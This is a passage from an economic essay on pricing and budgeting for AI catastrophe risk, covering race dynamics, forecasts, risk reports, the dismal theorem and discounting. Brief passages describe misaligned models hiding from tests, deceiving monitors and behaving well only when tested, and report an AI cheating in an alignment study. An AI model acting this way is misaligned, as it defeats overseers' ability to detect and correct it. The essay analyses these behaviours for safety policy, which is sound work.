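Waiting is worth −200, because the player faces the same danger without any chance of the prize. The player should therefore deploy, even though both would be better off if nobody did. Deploying is better than waiting by $80 billion whatever the disaster costs, because the expected loss is the same either way. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, since a larger loss gives more deployments a negative expected value without making waiting any more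 attractive.

He proposes two remedies. Players could share the prize, which would reduce the advantage of being first. Or the law could make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the loss to both players ($2 trillion in the example). A company worth less than that couldn't pay in full, so sharing the prize looks more practical for the largest disasters.

The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless of what the player does. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the disaster, and the harm the disaster would do matters again. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing. The argument also assumes that a second reckless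 developer adds no danger, but in the two-company table, each company that cuts safety creates a separate chance of disaster. If that chance is above one half, A should take care even when B doesn't.

Tan also claims that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too strong, because a small disaster can convince both companies that the danger is greater than they thought, and give each a reason to expect more caution from the other. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their training, although neither stopped competing.

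Fear could also restrain governments. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligent AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for a national race has severe problems even if one accepts much of its supporters' worldview.

Fear of disaster can therefore restrain rivals, but probably only at a much higher risk than the public should accept. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms would keep racing at a hazard of 9% a year, which adds up to a 59% chance of disaster over ten years. The society in Jones's model would refuse to use AI at a hazard of 2% a year, even if AI raised growth to 10%. The firms accept much more risk because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted some of the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

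Restraint also requires rivals to agree about the danger. Suppose A thinks each reckless company creates a 10% chance of disaster, while B thinks it is 40%. A will cut safety whatever B does. B knows this and cuts safety too, because its expected payoff is 36 if it cuts and 30 if it doesn't. B does this even though it believes the chance of disaster is 64% when both companies are reckless.

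## Can the risk, and the effect of spending on it, be measured?

Company A thinks each reckless developer creates a 10% chance of disaster, and company B thinks the chance is 40%. No AI has caused a disaster on that scale, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, whereas two insurers who disagreed that much about house fires could settle the question by counting fires.

### How engineers measure risk

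Where accidents are common, an analyst can estimate the risk by dividing the number of accidents by the number of chances for one to happen. If 1,000 chemical plants each have a 0.2% chance of an accident per year, the industry will have about 20 accidents in ten years, which is enough to estimate the risk to within about 45%.

When an accident is too rare to count, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause it. They count the smaller failures and multiply their rates. Suppose a tank at the plant explodes only if the cooling fails, the alarm fails and the relief valve sticks. If the cooling fails once every five years, and the alarm and the valve each fail one time in ten, the yearly risk is

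0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%.

This assumes that the alarm and the valve fail independently. If one cooling failure in 20 comes from a power cut that also disables both, the risk is about 1.2%, six times as high.

Judgment can be much further off. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100, according to Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right.

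Neither method works for an AI catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without one would rule out only yearly risks above 53%. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% a year would take almost 3,000 years without one, and the AI would have to stay the same throughout. The record is even less informative about extinction, since anyone able to read it will find no extinctions in it, however high the risk was.

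Growiec and Prettner's formula for the probability of doom combines four probabilities much as a fault tree combines failure rates, but nobody has measured those four. Lowering them all from 50% to 10% cuts the probability of doom from 19% to 0.2%, and raising them all to 90% increases it to 80%. AI safeguards are also less likely to fail independently than an alarm and a relief valve, because a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others.

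### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished these situations in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know the odds, from the structure of a game, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others. Economists now use "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on any probabilities.

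Critics of Knight rightly point out that people can always name the odds at which they would bet, and someone who has to make a decision may need such a number. But the number describes the person's opinion, and evidence may never show whose opinion was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe this century and another gives 10%. A safe century would favour the first forecaster by only 1.1 to 1.

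### What do experts predict?

The newest large set of estimates comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The median answers depended on how fast AI improves:

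| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't settle how much to spend in Jones's model. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the rapid-progress forecast is a risk of about 2.1% per decade, and the slow-progress forecast about 0.4%. Both are below the risk of about 2.4% above which spending is worthwhile in his main example, after the correction for units. The catastrophe in the panel's forecasts could also leave nine-tenths of people alive, so the risk to each person may be much lower than these percentages.

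The median also doesn't show how far experts disagree. If five equally credible experts give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 40%, the median is 1% but the average is about 10%. The marginal rule depends on expected harm, so the average is the right figure to use, but one worried expert can raise it a lot.

Older surveys asked about a different outcome, human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". People could lose control of their future without dying, so these answers can't be compared directly with the panel's. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, with a median answer of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 38% to 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

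Question wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They thought machines had an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In a similar survey in 2022, the date for tasks was 13 years later.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 survey and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions took an existential threat for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part, but such a check can't correct for leading questions.

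The newer panel has had trouble with wording too. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected. The answers don't give that probability, because an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would say so would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

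Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 70%. The panel also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Even if forecasters do well on such questions, they may not do well on a catastrophe unlike anything they have predicted before.

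### What do developers say about their own models?

Developers know things about their models that outside forecasters don't. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. It doesn't give a number, so anyone who wants to apply the marginal rule has to guess whether "low" means 0.01% or 2%.

The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this, because Anthropic treats the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as a sign that the models aren't severely misaligned.

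Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that tests would catch such a model 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if half of such models could hide from the tests completely, and the tests would catch the other half 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 2.8%. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

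Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

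The August report led to a similar split. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much Anthropic's development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

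Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help rivals go faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less evidence than METR for their separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but redacted nothing.

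These reviews are useful because they found errors and because METR disagreed publicly with the company it was reviewing. They support the view that a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was unlikely, but they don't give the probability of one from the models it will have in five years, which would matter more for a ten-year safety budget.

### What can tests and accidents show?

A test of what a model can do is most informative when the model fails. If experts try hard to get a model to help design a dangerous virus and it can't, criminals probably won't succeed with it either. Once a model passes, the test no longer rules anything out, and the risk depends on who uses the model, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now score too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of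 automated research for the tests to tell them apart.

Partial success is harder to interpret. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.2 model, 13 of 16 participants in an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, but complains that nobody knows what score would cross it. Without such a number, a company can decide after every test that its model fell short of the threshold.

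Accidents show what models do outside a planned test, if somebody notices them. Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three and missed one from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that those transcripts contained few other break-ins of that kind, but much weaker evidence about harm that doesn't leave the traces the search looked for.

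Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from four break-ins requires assuming how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose four accidents a year each do at least $1 million of damage. If accidents ten times as large are a tenth as common, the yearly probability of a $1 trillion accident is 0.0004%. If accidents a hundred times as large are a tenth as common, the probability is 0.4%, a thousand times higher. Four accidents are far too few to tell which pattern is right, and a catastrophe might have a different cause and follow neither pattern.

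### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Investors have money at stake, so economists have used market prices to infer what they expect. In a 2024 working paper, "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates", Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save, and when people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise.

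A standard formula for the real interest rate makes this precise:

r = ρ + δ + θg.

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, θ is relative risk aversion, and g is the growth rate of consumption. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction, θ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the rate is 4%. If people expected growth of 10%, the rate would be 16%. If they expected growth of 2% and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 5%.

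*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning to argue that investors did not expect AI to transform the world by 2043. The argument is fairly strong against near-certain explosive growth, because interest rates would be very high if investors expected it. It is much weaker against the extinction risks discussed in most of this debate. A 1% risk over ten years adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate. Even if the panel's 5% forecast for 2050 were entirely a risk of human extinction, it would add about 0.2 points. Changes that small would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy.

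Interest rates are limited evidence about AI risk for other reasons too. An investor who thinks others underestimate the risk of extinction can't collect afterwards, and can gain only by borrowing and spending more beforehand, which few lenders would finance for decades. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. If rates did rise, it would be unclear whether investors expected to get rich or to die. Share prices are also a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is, because they reflect the profits investors expect if the company survives.

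### How much difference does safety spending make?

The probability of catastrophe gets most of the attention, but the effectiveness of spending can matter more for the budget. In the plant example, the best budget in millions of dollars is

x = ln(k · p₀ · L)/k,

where k is the effectiveness of spending, p₀ the initial risk and L the loss. If k · p₀ · L is 1 or less, the best budget is zero. With k at 0.5 and p₀ at 2%, the effects of a tenfold error are:

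| What changes | Best budget, $1 billion loss | Best budget, $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.6 million | $9.2 million |
| Initial risk is ten times higher | $9.2 million | $13.8 million |
| Initial risk is a tenth as high | $0 | $4.6 million |
| Spending is ten times as effective | $0.9 million | $1.4 million |
| Spending is a tenth as effective | $0 | $46.1 million |

The probability and the loss appear only inside the logarithm, so a tenfold error in either moves the budget by $4.6 million. Effectiveness also appears outside it, so an error there can move the budget either way. If spending turns out to be a tenth as effective, the owner should spend nothing when the loss is $1 billion, but five times as much as before when the loss is $10 billion. The danger may still be unacceptable when the best budget is zero. In the $1 billion case, the plant would still cause $20 million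 of expected harm a year, and if its benefits are worth less than that, closing it is the better way to reduce the risk.

Most evidence about what AI safety work achieves concerns failures that researchers already know how to detect. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports that, in an August study of AI systems that do alignment research, Claude fixed all ten alignment failures and tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. If AI can repair such failures reliably, a given safety budget could pay for many more repairs. But someone would have to catch the cheating, since a repair that passed the test without fixing the failure would look like a success.

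Even ten genuine repairs don't translate into a known reduction in the probability of catastrophe. That depends on how much of the danger comes from failures like these, and on whether the repairs still work outside the test. Suppose the total risk is 5%, a fifth of it comes from known failures, and the repairs remove 90% of those failures in tests but work only half as well in real use. The risk then falls by

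5% × 20% × 90% × 50% = 0.45 percentage points.

If known failures account for only 1% of the danger, the same repairs lower the risk by about 0.02 points. The study's results would be identical in both cases. The repairs could also increase the risk if they taught a model to recognise tests and behave well only during them, because people would then trust it too much.

Companies can measure some safeguards more directly. They can plant 100 attempts at sabotage among a model's ordinary work and count how many the monitors catch. That shows how well the monitors work, when they are running, against attacks the company has thought of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for those chats over eleven months to April 2026. An estimate based on the filters' test results would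 have been wrong for all of those chats.

Counting accidents before and after a safety programme would be more convincing, but developers have too few accidents for this to work. If break-ins fell from four a year to one, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing a year that quiet even if safety hadn't improved. So the best measurements will probably come from small, frequent failures, and someone will still have to judge how much they reveal about large ones.

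### When safety work changes the danger itself

Some safety work also makes AI more capable, since a model that can repair alignment failures may be good at the research that produces stronger models. Suppose a project removes 10% of the risk at any given level of capability, but also speeds up development, which by itself would raise the risk from 5% to 6%. The risk ends up at 90% of 6%, or 5.4%, so the project has made people less safe. It could still be worth doing for its other benefits, but a company shouldn't count the project's whole cost as safety spending.

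The effect of safety spending also depends on what other developers do. If two developers each create a separate 10% chance of disaster, the total risk is 19%. If the first halves its risk, the total falls to 14.5%. If the second then feels safe enough to hurry, and its risk rises to 15%, the total returns to about 19%. But if the first publishes its method and the second uses it too, the total falls to just under 10%. The same research can therefore have almost no effect on the total risk, or about twice the effect the first developer expected, depending on how the second responds.

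This creates a problem for anyone who puts expert forecasts into Jones's formula, which starts from the risk if nobody spends anything on safety. Experts usually forecast the risk they think will remain after people's efforts to reduce it. Some of the panel's forecasters, for example, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If experts who forecast a 5% risk assume that such efforts will remove half of the danger, the formula should start from 10%. In the corrected version of Jones's main example, that raises the best budget from 8.3% of GDP to 15.8%. The 5% forecast could also turn out to be too low if a government took it as a reason to do less.

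## Does the method still hold when everyone could die?

Even if a society knew how likely an AI catastrophe was and how far each dollar would lower the risk, it would still have to put a value on what it could lose. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mostly from people's choices about small risks of death. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which many people could pay over several years. Avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which is more than most people could ever pay.

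Take a person with θ = 2 whose yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 today and death counts as 0. Suppose they will consume $1.67 million over the rest of their life, so that their VSL is six times that, or $10 million. To remove a risk of death p, they would give up at most a share w of their consumption, where

7 − 1/(1 − w) = 6(1 − p), so w = 6p/(1 + 6p).

To accept the same risk, they would demand a share a of extra consumption, where

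(1 − p)(7 − 1/(1 + a)) = 6.

| Risk of death | Risk × VSL | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $94,000 | $108,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $625,000 | $3.3 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.25 million | No amount is enough |

A person's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a risk, but not the compensation they may demand for accepting it. In the earlier illustration, no payment would persuade the person to accept a risk above one in seven.

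For small risks the two measures nearly agree, so an agency can use one VSL for both. At a 10% risk they differ by a factor of five, and the right one depends on who is entitled to what, which data on people's preferences can't settle. If the danger is an asteroid, it makes sense to ask what people would pay to remove it. If a company creates the danger, people can reply that they shouldn't have to pay to be left alone, and that the company should ask what payment they would accept to bear the risk.

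Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, uses formulas for wellbeing that account for people becoming poorer as they pay for safety, instead of simply multiplying a large risk by the value of a statistical life. But nobody has good evidence about how people would choose between wealth and a 10% chance of death.

### Is a shared death the same as many separate ones?

A one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid kills all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, eliminating that risk is worth $80 billion, the same as preventing 8,000 accidents that would each kill one person.

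There are good reasons to value the risk of extinction differently from the risk of an ordinary fatal accident. After an ordinary accident, relatives inherit the victim's savings, insurers pay, and other people carry on the victim's work. A worker who takes extra pay for a dangerous job can expect their family to keep the money. None of this would hold after extinction. The wage studies also leave out many of the people who mind danger most, but a shared catastrophe would kill them too. On the other hand, extinction would leave no bereaved relatives or orphans.

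Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proposed a number like the VSL for civilisation as a whole. He takes the ordinary VSL to be roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption, and suggests that the figure for civilisation could be much higher. If it is 1,000 times annual consumption and θ is 2, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 times, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and there is no market from which to estimate it.

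### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's paper is best known for what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns disasters whose size has no known limit. His main example is climate change. The theorem depends on fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average.

Two probability distributions can match closely for ordinary outcomes but differ enormously for extreme ones. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two curves for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is less than one in a million under the thin-tailed curve, but 1.4% under the fat-tailed curve.

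The theorem assumes that future consumption falls to e^(−y) of today's level, so that y = 1 leaves 37% and y = 4.6 leaves 1%, and that y follows a bell curve. If people knew that the curve's width was 1, the probability of a large fall would shrink extremely fast as y grows, roughly like e^(−y²/2).

But people have to estimate the width from a limited record, and a wider curve always remains possible. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a distribution with a fat tail. The probability then shrinks only like

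y^(−m),

where m grows with the amount of evidence.

Meanwhile, extra consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer. With constant θ, one more unit is worth e^(θy) times as much as today. Its expected value therefore depends on

y^(−m) · e^(θy),

and for large enough y, the second factor always grows faster than the first shrinks. With m at 10 and θ at 2, the product is about 0.002 at y = 5, 0.05 at y = 10, and 23,000 at y = 20. Adding it up over all possible falls gives infinity. More evidence raises m and so delays the explosion, but no finite amount prevents it. If θ is above 1, the expected loss of wellbeing is infinite too. Taken literally, society should give up nearly everything it has to make the disaster slightly less likely.

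### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that leave out many uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he illustrated the problem with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's formula for wellbeing implies that they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 followed by a million zeros, whereas real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

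Nordhaus also works out how fat the tail has to be. If the probability of very low consumption c shrinks like c^k, then the expected value of an extra unit is finite as long as

θ < k + 1.

He estimated k from the economic collapses of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and mostly got values around 4. He argues that even with k at 3, θ would have to be at least 4 to cause trouble, which is higher than people's behaviour normally implies. For falls in output of more than 70%, however, he estimated k at only about 2.4, so a θ of 3.4 would be enough to cause trouble. The most extreme of those data come from a single country, Liberia. These disasters also all left survivors and a functioning world outside, so we can't learn much from them about one that affects everybody.

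His best objection is that the original theorem includes no policy. An infinite expected loss is a reason to spend money only if the money changes the probability or size of the loss. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the harm they might do shouldn't affect how much people spend on defence.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, removes the infinity by limiting how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. He argues that it should be very large when people are close to starvation, but not infinite. In his example, a warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, which is much harsher than most climate models assume. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that each give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. With θ at 2, his formulas give these expected values for an extra unit of consumption, compared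 with 1 if there is no warming:

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

A fat tail therefore doesn't always justify more spending. If the limit is at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending, because it gives a higher chance of moderately bad outcomes.

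Weitzman had expected this reply. His original paper uses the value of civilisation to limit the loss, and he argues that the result is then finite but still large, and depends on where the analyst sets the limit. Pindyck's own example supports him, since raising the temperature limit from 6°C to 15°C nearly doubles the answer under a fat-tailed distribution. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses the same formula for wellbeing in his models. If that formula can't be trusted in extreme cases, conventional advice about those cases can't be trusted either.

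Weitzman also thinks conventional models make catastrophes look harmless. He says a standard damage formula puts the cost of 10°C of warming at 19% of output. If the warming came after two centuries of 2% growth, people would be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. Yet warming of 11°C to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population to periods of heat that kill within about six hours.

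As Nordhaus and Pindyck argue, Weitzman's theorem doesn't justify giving up nearly everything. But Weitzman is right that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on assumptions about outcomes far beyond anyone's experience. He doesn't claim to know how much extra caution this justifies.

### Does the theorem apply to extinction?

The infinity comes from assuming that people stay alive on almost no consumption. At y = 10, someone who now consumes $40,000 a year would have less than $2. They would already be dead, and the loss can't keep growing after that. If a life has a finite value, the loss of everyone now alive is also finite.

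For people alive today, the dismal theorem in its strict form therefore doesn't apply to extinction. It would apply more easily to a future in which people survived in extreme misery, if there were no limit to how much worse than death their lives could be.

Weitzman's weaker point still applies. He lists "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers his theorem might cover, along with pandemics and asteroids. He worries less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so a calculation of its risks depends heavily on assumptions about rare outcomes and the value of avoiding them. The loss could also become unlimited again if the calculation counts future people, because nobody knows how many there might be.

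### Why large projects can't be judged one by one

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when programmes to prevent catastrophes are large, it can be a mistake for a society facing several catastrophes to assess each programme separately and pay for every one whose benefits exceed its costs.

In their simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption. θ is 2, and welfare is

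−(1/C₀ + 1/C₁),

where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption at the later date. Both start at 1. If people prevent neither catastrophe, C₁ falls to a quarter and welfare is −5.

To prevent one catastrophe, people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption at both dates. To prevent both, they would give up 60%, not 80%. Now suppose that each programme costs 35%. Either one passes a benefit-cost test on its own, but the best choice is to buy only one:

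| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

Paying for one programme makes people poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more. But the threat of one catastrophe also raises the most they would pay to prevent the other, from 33% to 40%, because they expect to be poorer later and would value the saved consumption more.

Choosing the most worthwhile programme first can fail too. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes. If society can prevent only one, it should prevent the first. Preventing all three is better than that, but preventing only the second and third is best. Pindyck gives a more obvious example of the same problem. If people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of 12 catastrophes, they still can't pay 120% to avoid them all.

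Extinction risks interact in another way, because removing one makes it more valuable to remove the other. People saved from one disaster are then less likely to die in the next. With two independent 50% risks, the chance of survival is 25%. Removing one risk adds 25 percentage points, and then removing the other adds 50. With two risks of 1% each, this effect almost disappears.

A government can safely judge AI safety spending by itself if the budget is $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. But if the budget were 15.8% of GDP, the government would have to decide how much to spend on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change at the same time.

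### How much does the distant future count?

Over centuries, the discount rate can matter more than the size of the loss. A $1 trillion loss 200 years from now is valued at about $137 billion today at a 1% rate, $2.7 billion at 3%, and $1.3 million at 7%.

Economists discount money partly because they expect people to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less. That doesn't justify counting a later death for less, so the remaining reason is impatience, or ρ in the interest-rate formula. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, set ρ close to zero on the grounds that being born later doesn't make a person's wellbeing matter less. Supporters of a higher rate reply that people plainly do favour the near future, and that a government using a rate near zero would demand larger sacrifices than its citizens want to make. Pindyck thinks some of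 the Stern Review's assumptions, including its discount rate, are well outside the consensus.

Uncertainty lowers the appropriate rate. Weitzman uses a version of the formula that allows for unpredictable growth:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²s²,

where s measures how unpredictable growth is. With ρ at 1%, θ at 2 and growth at 2%, the rate would be 5% if growth were certain. If s is 2%, the rate hardly changes, but if s is 10%, it falls to 3%. In the dismal theorem nobody knows s, and the possibility that it is very large pushes the rate down without limit.

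People may also be unsure which discount rate is right. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average present value of a payment 20 years away is the same as its value at a single rate of about 2.6%. For a payment 200 years away, the equivalent rate is only 1.35%, because almost all of the average comes from the 1% case.

Future births show how much is at stake. Suppose that 100 million people are born each year and that humanity would last another million years if it avoided extinction. Counting each later birth for slightly less gives these totals:

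| Yearly discount on future lives | Future people, as counted today |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3 billion |
| 1% | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 100 billion |
| 0% | 100 trillion |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, counting future people adds about 40% to the eight billion alive now. At a rate of zero, future people outnumber those alive now by more than 12,000 to 1, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives. A constant risk of extinction from other causes lowers the total just as a discount rate does, so even at a zero discount rate, a risk of 1% a year would reduce the count to only 10 billion future people.

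### Is it a loss if people are never born?

The totals in the table matter only if it is bad for people not to come into existence. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With eight billion people alive, the last 1% is 80 million people, but their deaths would also prevent every later generation from existing.

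Parfit's judgment follows from the total view, on which the best outcome has the most wellbeing added up over everyone who ever lives. On that view, a happy life that never happens is a loss comparable to a happy life cut short. One difficulty, which Shulman and Thornley raise, is that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could then justify almost any sacrifice today. The total view also implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes.

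Other philosophers give no weight to lives that are never lived. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Someone who is never born misses nothing and has no complaint. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people and ruins their plans, including their hopes for their children, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

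The view that only harm to particular people matters has its own difficulties. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering, so they give some weight to people who don't exist yet. It is hard to explain why possible misery should count when possible happiness doesn't. Large policies also change who meets whom and therefore which children are born. A policy that leaves the world worse may harm none of the people who later live in it, because they would not otherwise have existed, and then this view gives no reason to object on their behalf.

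Some people take a middle position and give possible lives less weight than actual ones, or count a life only if it is better than some minimum standard. Shulman and Thornley count only what living citizens choose to pay. This is a sensible basis for a democratic government's budget, but it gives future people only as much weight as present voters want to give them.

A society can agree that some safety spending is worthwhile without agreeing on how much future generations count, since most of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation goes to people already alive. That disagreement matters much more for how much to spend. Including one future generation nearly doubles Jones's published figure, and including all of them could justify any amount of spending that lowers the risk at all. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to limit the value of the future, much as Pindyck limits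 the value of consumption.

### Objections that no price can answer

A benefit-cost test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, but after an extinction nobody is left to pay or be paid. Any compensation would have to come beforehand. A developer that imposes a 20% risk can't claim that people with θ = 2 would have agreed to it at the right price. Even at 1%, when fair compensation exists, a developer that doesn't pay it has imposed the risk on people without their consent.

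Future people are in a worse position because they can't agree, refuse or pay. They appear in the calculation only if someone alive today decides to include them.

Using each person's own willingness to pay would also make poor people's lives count for less. In the illustration with θ = 2, someone who consumes half the average would pay only about a fifth as much as the average person for the same small cut in risk. A project that moved a danger from a rich neighbourhood to a poor one would then pass the test. Agencies avoid this within a country by using one VSL for everyone, but that doesn't ensure that the people who bear the risk share the benefits.

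A good calculation can partly account for irreversibility by including the value of keeping options open. Weitzman points out that this argument applies in both directions, since expensive investments in safety can be irreversible too. But a society that undervalues its own survival may never get to correct the mistake, whereas an agency that sets its value of a statistical life too low for road safety can correct it after a few years of unnecessary deaths.

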